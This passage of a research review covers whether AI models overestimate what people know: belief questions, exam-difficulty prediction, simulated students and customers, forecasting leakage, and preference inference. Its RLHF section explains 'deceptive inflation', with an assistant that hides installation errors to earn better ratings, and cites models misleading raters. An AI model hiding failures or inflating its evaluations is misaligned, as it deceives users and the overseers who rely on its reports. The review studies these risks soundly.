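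That difference alone doesn't show that checking caused the errors, since some prompts might both encourage checking and make the question harder. So Nguyen and Salim added instructions about fact-checking. For "believe" and three similar expressions, accuracy on false claims rose from 48% to 81% when they told the model that its job was to answer the question about the user's stated belief, not to fact-check. Accuracy fell to 37% when the instruction required fact-checking.

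Most of the improvement seems to have come from telling the models not to check the claim. The successful instruction also contained a reminder of what the question was about, but accuracy was only 57% with a version that had the same reminder and left fact-checking optional.

This is good evidence that the KaBLE result mainly reflects confusion about the task rather than an overestimate of what users know. The evidence comes from open-weight models, though, and their results varied widely. With "I believe", accuracy on false claims ranged from 25% for the smallest Llama model to 97% for the largest Gemma model. With the instruction not to check facts, four of the ten models reached 100%, while the smallest Llama model reached 66%.

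The error can still do harm whatever its cause. A tutor needs to know that a student believes the myth about the brain to correct it, and a doctor may need an accurate record of what a patient believes about a medicine. Instructing a model not to fact-check would help it record the patient's beliefs accurately, but Nguyen and Salim warn that this could also suppress corrections that users need.

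## Can language models set aside what they know to predict less-informed people?

Two practical tasks require a model to reason as if it lacked some of what it learned in training. Exam boards want models to predict which questions students will find hard, and researchers want to test models' forecasting by having them predict past events without using any knowledge of the outcomes.

### Predicting which exam questions are hard

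Exam boards usually find out how hard a new question is by trying it on students, which is slow and risks leaking the question. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 21 language models could estimate difficulty instead. The study used 4,183 questions from the US medical licensing exam (USMLE), a Cambridge English reading test, and the verbal and maths parts of the SAT, an American college admissions test. Students' results had already shown how hard each question was.

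The models saw each question with its correct answer and rated its difficulty. Li and colleagues compared the ratings with the students' results using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orderings of the questions match and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlations averaged 0.28 overall, with subject averages from 0.13 for the medical questions to 0.41 for SAT maths. Only four of the 84 correlations were above 0.5.

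The weakest models did very badly, but beyond a certain point greater ability didn't reliably help. GPT-4.1 had the highest average correlation, 0.44, while GPT-5 averaged 0.34 even though it answered more of the questions correctly. Telling models to rate the questions as if they were a weak, average or strong student had inconsistent effects. Averaging the ratings from all these prompts raised GPT-5's correlation to 0.47, but Li and colleagues think this was because random errors cancelled out, not because the model imitated students well.

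Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, obtained somewhat better results with newer models. They used the same USMLE questions and 528 others from PANCE, the US licensing exam for physician assistants. Claude Opus 5's ratings had correlations of 0.44 for the USMLE and 0.49 for PANCE on the questions set aside for testing. GPT-5 had scored 0.36, but on the full set of USMLE questions and with different prompts, so the difference isn't a clean measure of progress. Combining several kinds of evidence from smaller open-weight models worked about as well as using Claude Opus 5.

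They also found that models judged difficulty better when comparing two questions than when rating one at a time. For the best open-weight model, comparisons raised the correlation from 0.35 to 0.42 on the USMLE and from 0.41 to 0.44 on PANCE. Judging which of two questions is harder doesn't require knowing how able the students are or what a rating of 60 means, so some of the error in single-question ratings may come from using the scale incorrectly.

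### Is this the curse of knowledge?

Li and colleagues describe some of their results as a curse of knowledge, which is the mistake of assuming that other people share one's knowledge. But they measured several different failures. A model may rank questions in the wrong order of difficulty, or be unable to reproduce a weak student's errors, without making that mistake.

A low rank correlation is poor evidence of the curse of knowledge, because it shows only that a model misjudged which questions are hard. As with Tullis and Feder's students, that is a separate error from overestimating how many people know the answers.

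The ratings were also skewed towards the easy end of the scale, which is closer to what the curse predicts. Li and colleagues conclude that advanced models overestimate students. But on the USMLE, the true difficulty values ran from 0 to 1.3, while the prompt gave the range as 0 to 1 and didn't define the values in between, so even a model with an exact estimate of how many students would succeed could still have given the wrong number.

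When Li and colleagues told the models to answer the questions as weak students, the models' scores usually changed by less than a percentage point. GPT-5's score on SAT maths fell only from 92.4% to 91.4%. The models failed to imitate weak students, but this is different from misjudging them. A maths teacher may find it hard to invent convincing wrong answers and still know who will struggle with a question.

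To test for the curse of knowledge, researchers would have to vary what a model knows and see whether its expectations of students change, as psychologists do with people. Neither difficulty study allows this comparison, because both gave the models the correct answer to every question they judged. Li and colleagues did check whether models rated questions as harder if they had got them wrong themselves when the answer was hidden. Between a question a model had got wrong and one it had got right, the model rated the first as harder only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Models that projected their own abilities onto students question by question should have done this much more often. They could still have overestimated students throughout, since seeing the answers may have made every question look easy.

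*Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026) provides more direct evidence of overestimation. Ten students had solved chemistry problems with tutoring software while thinking aloud. At each of 630 steps, GPT-4.1 estimated the probability that the student would get the next step right. Its estimates averaged 69%, but the students succeeded only about 36% of the time. When Borchers and colleagues also gave the model the problem statement, the student's earlier entries and the tutor's feedback, its average estimate rose to 83%.

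We would expect this under the curse of knowledge, because a model that can see the whole problem can solve it, and the next step may then seem obvious. But GPT-4.1's predictions were much less optimistic when it had to answer yes or no. It predicted success on 42% of steps, or 56% with the extra information. Much of the original error must therefore have come from how the model expressed probabilities. That doesn't explain as easily why the extra information raised both kinds of prediction by about 14 points. Even so, the rise may not have come from the model's ability to solve the problem, because Borchers and colleagues added several things at once.

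### Simulated students who know too much

Developers use simulated students to test exams and tutoring software, so the inability to imitate a weak student matters even if it isn't the curse of knowledge. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, compared simulated pupils with 2,359 real pupils in Norway, aged 8 to 11. The real pupils answered 69% of reading questions correctly. Six models scored between 96% and 99% when told to answer as a typical fifth-grader, who might sometimes be wrong. Random guessing got only 38% right, but the spread of its scores was closer to the real pupils' than any model's was.

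Balog and Bakken then had the model read the text and write down at most four facts. The software removed the text before the model answered from its list. The gap between simulated and real pupils' average scores fell from 27–30 percentage points to 3–13. As with the role-playing characters, removing information worked better than telling the model to act as if it didn't have it.

The simulated pupils now made about the right number of mistakes, but often on the wrong questions. The difficulty of each question for them correlated with its difficulty for real pupils at only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the model. A second group of real pupils reached 0.90, and random guessing reached 0.41, probably because some types of question are easier to guess. Keeping facts at random worked about as well as letting the model choose the important ones. The method therefore makes the model answer fewer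 questions correctly without reproducing how a child reads.

Another approach is to use models that find the questions difficult themselves. Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Take Out Your Calculators*, simulated classrooms of students with different abilities. Given an easy maths question and a hard one, their method correctly identified the harder one 77% to 90% of the time. Models that were weaker at maths often imitated struggling students better. *One LLM Does Not Simulate All Students* (2026) matches each student with a model of similar ability, which made the simulations less biased than using a single model for everyone.

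Xiong and colleagues likewise found that the largest models were not always the most useful simulated examinees. On the USMLE, Mistral Small's (24 billion parameters) confidence in the right answer had a correlation of 0.33 with difficulty for real examinees. For GPT-OSS-120B, about five times as large, the correlation was 0.02. A model that gets nearly every question right reveals little about which ones are hard, but a weak model is useful only if it tends to miss the same questions as people do.

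Greater ability can help when the prompt specifies what the student gets wrong. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied simulations in which teachers practise with a student who has particular misconceptions about arithmetic or science. They examined 130 conversations in which the simulated student had departed from its assigned knowledge at least once. Most often, it showed knowledge or used methods that it shouldn't have had.

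Xu and colleagues tested whether some of these failures would happen again. In the subtraction cases, GPT-5.3 credited the pupil with too much knowledge 62% of the time when it saw only the teacher's last question, and 70% to 90% of the time when it also saw the preceding conversation. Some of that increase may be because the researchers had selected conversations in which this model had already failed, but most other models showed a similar pattern.

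More capable models generally made the mistake less often. This seems to conflict with the results from Norway, but the tasks are different. A description of a misconception specifies which mistake to make, while a model told to "act like a fifth-grader" has to work out what a child would get wrong. Extra reasoning didn't help, and slightly increased failures in conversations.

### Simulated customers and survey respondents

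Market researchers also use models to simulate people answering surveys, including people who have never heard of a product. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, tested whether a model's own knowledge affects the answers it gives for such people. They paired obscure real things with invented ones that had similar names, such as psyllium husk, a dietary supplement, and "Psyllyer humb". The prompt described a person who knew little about the subject and had never heard of the item. If the model set aside what it knew, the simulated person should have no more reason to like the real item than the invented one.

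When the facts about the real items were favourable, the simulated people rated them 0.32 points higher than the invented ones on a seven-point scale. All five models showed this difference. Yet when the researchers asked the people simulated by two of the models whether they knew the real items, they did not claim to in any of 96 answers.

In another version of the experiment, low-knowledge characters gave the invented items an average of 3.37, while experts who were free to use the model's knowledge gave the real ones an average of 5.51. The 0.32-point difference is about 15% of this 2.14-point gap, which suggests a curse weight of roughly 0.15.

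Results were mixed for items with unfavourable facts. Simulated people rated harmful household chemicals 0.57 points lower than invented ones, as expected if the model's knowledge of the dangers affected the ratings. But they rated brands with bad records 0.63 points higher than invented brands. The model may treat real names as more trustworthy because they are familiar, much as people find a quiz question easier when it is familiar.

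A simpler explanation may also be that real names sound more convincing than invented ones, even to someone who has never heard either. Lee and colleagues matched the names as closely as they could, but did not ask people unfamiliar with the items to rate them. Without those ratings, it is hard to know how much of the 0.32 points is an error.

Simulated customers can make AI systems look better than they are. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that customer-service agents completed 63.6% of tasks with real people, but up to 77.8% with simulated ones. The simulated customers volunteered more specific information and were more patient and polite. They may have been easier to help because they explained themselves well, whether or not they also knew more than real customers would.

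### Do models explain things at too high a level?

A model that overestimates a user's knowledge might give explanations the user can't follow, but there is little direct evidence on whether this happens systematically. The closest test is *KnowSim* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which examines how well assistants match their explanations to what a user already understands. *KnowSim* breaks a topic into ideas, some of which depend on others. A simulated user can learn a new idea only after learning the ones it depends on, and learns less when an answer contains too much at once.

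The researchers checked the simulation against 705 conversations between real people and assistants. When people clearly preferred one assistant, the simulation favoured the same one 73–74% of the time. Of the nine models they then tested, DeepSeek V4 taught simulated novices the most, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was best for advanced users.

This suggests that a model's way of explaining things suits some users better than others, but not that models' explanations are usually too advanced. Even if they are, the models may not be overestimating what users know. The researchers point out that training rewards models for putting a comprehensive answer in a single message. A model trained this way could correctly identify a user as a beginner and still overwhelm them.

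### Forecasting events that have already happened

Ideally, researchers would test a model's forecasting by asking it about future events and waiting for the outcomes. To save time, some ask about past events and tell the model to ignore everything it learned after a certain date. Hindsight bias distorts this kind of judgment in people.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this method on nine models with 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The prompt told the models to use only what was known before 1 January 2023. The answers to 201 of the questions were known before any of the models' training data ended, so the models had probably seen them. The answers to the other 276 came too late for any of the models to have seen them.

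The researchers scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't):

Brier score = (p − y)²

If a model gives an event an 80% chance and it happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. If it doesn't happen, the score is 0.64. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

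If the models had ignored what they knew, they should have scored about the same on both sets of questions. They did better on the earlier ones, and telling them to ignore later knowledge closed only 48% of the gap. The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and international affairs. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that widely reported events, such as elections, are harder for a model to set aside. The instruction still had more effect on the models than a similar one had on Fischhoff's students.

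The earlier questions might have been easier, so the researchers compared two models on the same questions from the last three months of 2024. GPT-5.1's training data ended in September 2024, before the answers were known, while DeepSeek-V3.2's ended around the turn of the year. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. On questions too recent for either model, DeepSeek was slightly worse, at 0.23 against 0.21. Since DeepSeek was not a better forecaster in general, its advantage in late 2024 most likely came from its later training data.

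Human forecasters on Metaculus also found the two sets of questions about equally hard, scoring 0.232 on the earlier ones and 0.243 on the later ones. The models' gaps were several times larger, even with the instruction. Together, these comparisons make it unlikely that a difference in difficulty explains the result.

### Why clean reasoning can be misleading

Models specially trained in reasoning had a larger gap than the others, 0.086 compared with 0.064. When all the models had to write out their reasoning first, the gaps were 0.097 and 0.067. Almost 99% of the reasoning models' explanations contained no reference to anything after the cutoff date, so a researcher who checked only the explanations would have thought the models were following the instruction.

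Gemini 2.5 Pro's forecast in one case put the chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024 at 4%, with the explanation that wars rarely end so quickly. A sensible person could have said the same in January 2023, so the explanation alone can't show whether the forecast drew on information about later events. The evidence comes from the model's scores over many questions.

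Li, Wang and colleagues argue that reasoning models learn to construct acceptable arguments for outcomes they already know, because training rewards them both for following instructions and for reaching the right answer. That is possible, but the experiment didn't test it. The reasoning models may also remember more outcomes, which would give them a larger gap even if they were just as good as the other models at ignoring what they knew. The experiment included only three reasoning models and six others.

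The experiment shows that models use later knowledge in their own forecasts, but it doesn't show that they expect other people to have had that knowledge. Researchers could test for the curse of knowledge by asking models to predict what Metaculus forecasters said at the time, since the website records their forecasts.

### Detecting and preventing leaks from the future

Financial researchers face the same problem when they test whether a model could have predicted past share prices. They can remove company names from news headlines so that the model can't easily connect a story with what happened next. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) cites Glasserman and Lin, who used anonymized headlines to separate the effects of hindsight from those of general knowledge about a company.

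Researchers can also look for signs that a model remembers the outcome. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) measures how much probability a model that is asked to recall what happened to a company puts on a definite answer rather than on saying that it doesn't know. For Llama 3.3 70B, this probability fell sharply for dates after its training data ended. In 6,619 questions about later quarters, it never reached one in 100,000. The measure can help researchers identify forecasts that may depend on memory.

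*Fake Date Tests* (2026) checks whether models follow an instruction to ignore later knowledge when they forecast the economy. The prompt provides economic statistics but gives a false cutoff date, such as 15 May 2002. A model that uses only the statistics and general economic principles should make the same forecast whatever the date. If the date changes the forecast, the model is probably using knowledge of that period.

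The most thorough remedy is to train a model only on text from before the event. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a series of models whose training data end in different years. To check that the data contained no later text, the researchers measured how well each model predicted the wording of documents from different dates. The predictions of the model with a 2020 cutoff grew steadily worse for documents written after that year, and the other models showed the same decline after their own cutoffs.

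The researchers then compared two ways of predicting share prices from headlines. One used a model whose training had ended the year before each headline appeared, and the other used their 2024 model for every year. They report that the 2024 model's later knowledge made its predictions look better than they should.

Training a model only on text from before a cutoff date keeps out later knowledge, which would remain if the model were just told to ignore it. But developers need a separate model for each cutoff date, and models with early cutoffs have less text to learn from. Li, Wang and colleagues recommend testing existing models only on events that happened after their training data ended. This avoids the cost of training new models, but newer models have fewer such events to be tested on. Neither approach would make a model reason like a typical fifth-grader, because a cutoff date can't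 separate what a child knows from what an adult knows.

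## What happens when a system infers preferences from people who know less than it does?

Many AI systems have to infer people's preferences from their choices, a task researchers call reward inference. A reward is a number that represents how much a person values an outcome. To infer it, a system needs a model of how people choose that includes what they know. If the system knows more than the person and ignores the difference, it can conclude that the person wants the opposite of what they do want.

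### The mislabelled tins

Suppose a kitchen has two tins, one labelled tea and one labelled coffee, and someone has swapped their contents. A household robot saw the swap, but Dana didn't. She comes in to make a drink and takes the tin labelled tea. The robot has to work out which drink she prefers, and it starts by treating tea and coffee as equally likely.

Her favourite drink has a reward of 1 and the other has a reward of 0. People sometimes pick the option they like less, so in the robot's model the probability that she takes a tin is proportional to exp(2 × expected reward). This exponential is about 7.39 for the tin she thinks holds her favourite and 1 for the other. The model therefore gives a probability of 7.39 / 8.39, or 88%, that she takes the tin she thinks holds her favourite.

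A robot that models Dana's belief infers that she expected tea in the tin she took. She would take this tin 88% of the time if she likes tea and 12% of the time if she likes coffee, so the robot puts the chance that she likes tea at 88%. A robot that assumes she knows what is in the tins concludes that she meant to choose coffee, and the same calculation puts the chance that she likes tea at 12%.

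Now suppose the robot isn't sure whether she knows about the swap, and gives a probability of w to her knowing. She has no way of knowing, so all of w is error, and it plays the same role as the curse weight. If w is 0.4, the robot begins with four possibilities.

| Dana likes | Knows about the swap | Starting probability | Chance of taking the "tea" tin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | No | 30% | 88% |
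| Coffee | Yes | 20% | 88% |
| Tea | Yes | 20% | 12% |
| Coffee | No | 30% | 12% |

After one choice, the robot puts the chance that she likes tea at 58%. Suppose she keeps taking the same tin without tasting the result. Each choice counts against the last two possibilities, which soon become negligible. But the first two predict her choices equally well, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at 30 to 20 however many choices she makes. The robot's confidence that she likes tea therefore rises towards a limit of 60%. For any w, the limit is 1 − w. If w is 1, more data makes the robot's inference worse, and its confidence that she likes tea falls from 12% after one choice to 2% after two.

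This limit assumes that Dana either knows about the swap every time or never does. If the robot thought she might know on some mornings and not others, independently each time, her repeated choices would eventually make it certain of her preference. If w was below 0.5, it would decide that she likes tea, and if w was above 0.5, that she likes coffee.

The robot needs a different kind of choice, one in which Dana can see what she is taking. If someone moves the tea and coffee into glass jars and she takes the tea, the robot's confidence rises from 60% to 92%.

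### Inferring beliefs and preferences together

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a program that weighs explanations like the robot with four possibilities, but with many more to compare. It takes as input the route a simulated person walks through a grid of streets to get lunch. It evaluates combinations of what the person likes, which places they think are open, how easily they give in to temptation and how randomly they act. Each combination becomes more probable the better it predicts the route.

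In one case, the person takes a long route to a vegetarian café, and a noodle shop is closed. They may have been avoiding a doughnut shop that would have tempted them, or heading for the noodle shop without knowing it was closed. The program links what the person believed to what they wanted. If they were confident that the noodle shop was open, a love of noodles best explains the route, but if they knew it was closed, the route is no evidence of how much they like noodles. A system that assumed everyone knew about the closure would miss the possibility that the person was heading for the noodle shop.

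The researchers asked 71 people to explain either this route or another. For both routes, the program and the participants agreed on the three most likely kinds of explanation. One participant wrote that the man had been heading for the noodle shop, found it closed and settled for the café. So people who know about a closure can readily consider that someone else doesn't know about it, at least when that person's behaviour is puzzling.

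But agreement with human judges doesn't show that the program was right. The simulated person had no real preferences to check against, and human judges can suffer from the curse of knowledge themselves. Evans and colleagues made finding another standard a priority for future work.

People can also work out what someone knows when that person knows more than they do. In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024), 100 people watched a player collect keys from boxes to reach a gem. The player knew where the keys were, but the observers didn't. When a player who needed a blue key walked past a box, observers concluded that the player didn't think the key was in it. Observers' ratings of what the player believed had a correlation of 0.92 with those of a program that inferred goals and beliefs together, and 0.64 with those of a program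 that knew where everything was and assumed the player did too. The better program also assumed that the player knew everything, which was true in this game but is wrong in Dana's case.

A system can also learn what people believe by watching them when it already knows their goal. If a guest asks Dana for tea and she takes the tin labelled tea, her choice tells the robot about her knowledge rather than her taste, and the probability that she knows about the swap falls from 40% to 8%. The drinks she makes for herself can then raise the robot's confidence that she likes tea to as much as 92%.

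Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, applied this idea to mistaken beliefs about how controls work. Their method starts with a person's actions in tasks with known goals and finds a set of beliefs under which those actions make sense. It then uses those beliefs to infer what the person wants in new tasks. One known task isn't enough, because any action would make sense if the person expected it to lead straight to the goal. A single set of beliefs is less likely to explain actions aimed at several different goals unless it is close to what the person actually believes.

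Twelve people played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. They often crashed, and seemed to underestimate gravity. The method inferred that they were playing as if the game ran more slowly than it did. It then replaced each of their inputs with the one that would produce the movement they seemed to expect. With this assistance, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. This suggests that the inferred beliefs were useful, although the assistance also slowed the spacecraft by 30%, which might have helped regardless of what the players believed.

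The researchers tested whether their method could recover preferences from simulated people with false beliefs. A standard method that assumed these people's beliefs were correct learned the wrong rewards, while the researchers' method, which used the inferred beliefs, learned accurate ones. A third method, which tried to learn beliefs and rewards from the same behaviour, did better than chance but much worse than theirs. That fits a 2017 proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that behaviour alone can't separate what people want from how rationally they pursue it.

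Reddy and colleagues assumed that people's beliefs stay the same, but Dana would soon taste the coffee and might change hers. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied how to infer preferences from someone whose choices are still improving. They proved accuracy guarantees for some methods and proved that in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

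### What the rater didn't see

Chatbot developers often infer preferences from ratings. They show people pairs of outputs, ask which is better, and train a reward model to give higher scores to the kind of output people prefer. They then train the chatbot to earn high scores from the reward model. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The usual way to fit a reward model assumes that a rater prefers output A to output B with probability

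P(A over B) = σ(β[R(A) − R(B)])

R is the value of everything the AI did, and β measures how consistently raters choose the better output. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the difference into a probability. With two options, this is the rule from the tin example, where β was 2.

But raters can only judge what they see. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, therefore used a different formula:

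P(A over B) = σ(β[E(R | o_A) − E(R | o_B)])

Here o_A is what the rater saw of A, and E(R | o_A) is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. The usual formula, like the robot with a w of 1, treats raters as if they knew the full outcome.

One of Lang and colleagues' examples is an AI assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the user. Suppose a successful installation is worth 1 and a failure with a visible error is worth 0. A hidden failure is worth −1, because the user goes on thinking the software works. A rater compares a visible failure with a run that shows no errors. The second run is a hidden failure, but the rater thinks there is a 70% chance it succeeded. Its expected value to the rater is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1), or 0.4. If β is 2, the rater prefers it 69% of the time. Someone who had seen everything would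 prefer it only 12% of the time.

To match the 69% preference for the hidden failure, a reward model fitted with the usual formula has to score it 0.4 above the visible one, although it is actually worth 1 less. Asking more raters with the same belief would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

Suppose half of all installations fail. An assistant that shows its errors has an average true value of 0.5 but an average score of 0.2, because the reward model gives 0.4 to its successes and 0 to its failures. An assistant that hides its errors has an average true value of 0 but scores 0.4 every time. Training on these scores will therefore favour hiding errors.

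Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which the AI gets a better score by making people overestimate it more. They call the opposite problem overjustification, in which the AI does worse work to avoid being underestimated. For example, if a successful installation normally produces no message, a suspicious rater may think the AI skipped it, so the AI may learn to print a long log that the user doesn't want.

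They proved that when RLHF favours a worse behaviour over one that is truly best, the worse behaviour must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, raters who follow the second formula exactly, and observations fully determined by what happened. It doesn't establish how often real systems behave this way.

Real raters have sometimes overrated the work of AI systems. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which AI models misled people with limited time or expertise into overrating the models' answers and computer programs.

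### Correcting for what raters believe

If developers know what raters believe, they can fit the reward model with the second formula. In the installation example, the 69% then tells them that

0.7 × (value of success) + 0.3 × (value of hidden failure) = 0.4

The true values, 1 for success and −1 for a hidden failure, satisfy this equation, but so do 0.4 for both, or 0.1 for success and 1.1 for a hidden failure. Ratings of runs without visible errors determine only the weighted average of the two values, so even a system with a perfect model of the rater's beliefs might reward hidden errors.

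Lang and colleagues call the remaining uncertainty the ambiguity. It is the set of all changes to the outcomes' values that would leave the rater's expectations, and therefore the ratings, unchanged. They proved that unlimited comparisons determine the values up to this ambiguity and a constant added to all of them.

Different evidence can sometimes remove the ambiguity. Suppose that some runs contain a suspicious detail, and raters think these have only a 20% chance of being successful. If raters prefer such a run to a visible failure 23% of the time, its expected value must be −0.6. This gives a second equation:

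0.2 × (value of success) + 0.8 × (value of hidden failure) = −0.6

Only 1 and −1 satisfy both.

Lang and Forré generalized this condition. They describe an outcome by its features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball, because people don't imagine every possible sequence of events. A rater's feedback depends on the features they believe are present. The ambiguity disappears if the true features of every possible outcome can be written as a weighted combination of the features raters believe they see in different observations. In the robot-hand experiment, a developer who knew that a rater thought the hand had grasped the ball could use the positive feedback to reward grasping instead.

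Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four small simulations. The corrected method produced the best behaviour in three of them, and the usual method in none. In the fourth, the AI still hid its errors because some ambiguity remained. The researchers attribute one of the three successes to luck, since their theory predicted ambiguity there too. They also programmed the simulated raters' beliefs, whereas a developer would have to estimate what real raters believe.

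They proved that small errors in the developer's estimate of raters' beliefs lead to only small errors in the inferred values, provided there is no ambiguity. But the developer's error may not be small. A developer who knows that an assistant hid an error has to judge how suspicious an uninformed rater would be, and the curse of knowledge distorts this kind of judgment. Lang and Forré show that a developer doesn't need to know the raters' exact beliefs if they use a model flexible enough to represent them. They suggest building it from the internal workings of an existing AI model, but haven't tested this.

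Giving raters more information removes the need to model what they are missing. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating the consequences of a chatbot's advice and showing them to the rater before asking for feedback. The rater no longer has to predict whether the advice will work, so the chatbot gains less from making the rater too optimistic. However, hindsight bias could make raters blame sensible advice for an unlucky result. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares ways to help a weaker judge evaluate a stronger model's answers, including a debate and advice from a single AI.

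### Flaws that raters overlook

Raters can also miss a flaw in an answer they have read in full. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that two answers may get nearly equal numbers of votes because they are about equally good, or because an important difference is hard to notice. In Xing's model, raters' choices depend on

log odds = default + attention × true difference

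The default covers influences such as the order of the answers. If the default is zero and 55% of raters prefer the better answer, the true difference could be 0.1 with an attention of 2, or 2 with an attention of 0.1. The usual method uses the same attention for every comparison, so it underestimates a large difference that raters barely notice.

Learning from less-informed raters can put answers in the wrong order even when most raters are right on each comparison. In one of Xing's examples, answers A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. Raters can prefer A to B and A to C 60% of the time each, and B to C 88% of the time. The usual method then scores B highest. It has to give each answer a single score, and B's large win over C raises its score, while A's narrow win over C holds A's score down. Xing proved that comparisons alone can't separate value, attention and defaults, so more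 votes wouldn't help.

Xing looked for signs of this problem in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a platform where people compare chatbots' answers. A single score for each chatbot could not account for about 4.2% of the variation in the results, compared with an average of 2.5% expected from chance. The difference was statistically significant, but Xing notes that combining votes from different people on different questions could also have produced it.

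Recording how long raters take might help distinguish a close comparison from one where they missed something. In an experiment where 25 people judged the angles of bars on a screen, they took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to the target angle and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. But response times are unlikely to reveal a flaw that gave raters no reason to hesitate.

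### A built-in assumption or a learned bias?

Reward models can have these problems without overestimating what raters know. In the installation example, the fitted model correctly predicts that raters will prefer the hidden failure 69% of the time. As a forecast of ratings, it has a curse weight of zero. The mistake comes from treating the score as the value of the full outcome. Developers build that assumption into the formula, so the model doesn't have to learn it.

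A reward model that had learned a curse of knowledge would mispredict the raters' choices. To test for this, researchers could show a reward model the full record of a run, including errors the raters couldn't see, and have it predict their choices. Suppose 69% of raters prefer the run with the hidden failure, 12% would prefer it if they knew everything, and the model predicts 52%. Its curse weight would be (69 − 52) / (69 − 12), or about 0.3. No published study appears to have measured this in a trained reward model.

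Such a bias could be useful. A model that predicted 52% would score the hidden failure only 0.04 above the visible one, instead of 0.4. It would be worse at predicting ratings, but its scores would be closer to the true values. The used-car dealer's mistake similarly brings the price of a faulty car closer to what it is worth.

### Do language models expect people to be too rational?

Language models can also infer what people want without a separate reward model, so their assumptions about how people choose matter. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested five models on 9,831 choices people had already made between gambles. For example, a person might choose between a certain $5 and a 50% chance of $12. The gamble is worth $6 on average, but many people prefer to avoid the risk.

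When GPT-4o reasoned before answering, its predictions of people's choices had a correlation of 0.94 with a rule that always picks the option worth more on average. People's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48. GPT-4o usually gave one definite answer for each problem, which may exaggerate the contrast. But the models' correlations with the rule were only slightly lower when they predicted what percentage of people would choose each option. When GPT-4o was asked what monkeys would choose, its predictions were less rational than its predictions about people, and closer to what people actually chose.

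Liu and colleagues then tested the reverse problem of inferring preferences from choices. The language models ranked 47 decisions by how strongly each one suggested that someone liked a particular sweet. For example, choosing it over two other sweets together is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else was on offer. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's rankings, and both closely matched what a rational model would infer. People seem to assume that others are more rational than they really are, and the language models' rankings reflected the same assumption.

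This mistake differs from the curse of knowledge because it concerns how people use information rather than what information they have. The people choosing between gambles could see all the odds and prizes. But the two errors can reinforce each other. If β is 2, a robot that wrongly assumes Dana knows what is in the tins gives a 12% chance that she likes tea. If it also overestimates how consistently she chooses, with a β of 4, it lowers that chance to 2% and becomes more confident in the wrong conclusion.

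Liu and colleagues ran their inference experiments in April and May 2024, on five models that are now old. Most later research has addressed different questions. *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (2024) found that models could learn people's aversion to risk from their choices, but not their aversion to disappointment. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) studied models' own answers to economic problems. More advanced models gave more human-like answers to problems about preferences, but often gave rational answers to problems about beliefs. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) also examines models' own decisions. These studies don't show whether current models expect people to be too rational, because a model can choose rationally and still predict that people won't.
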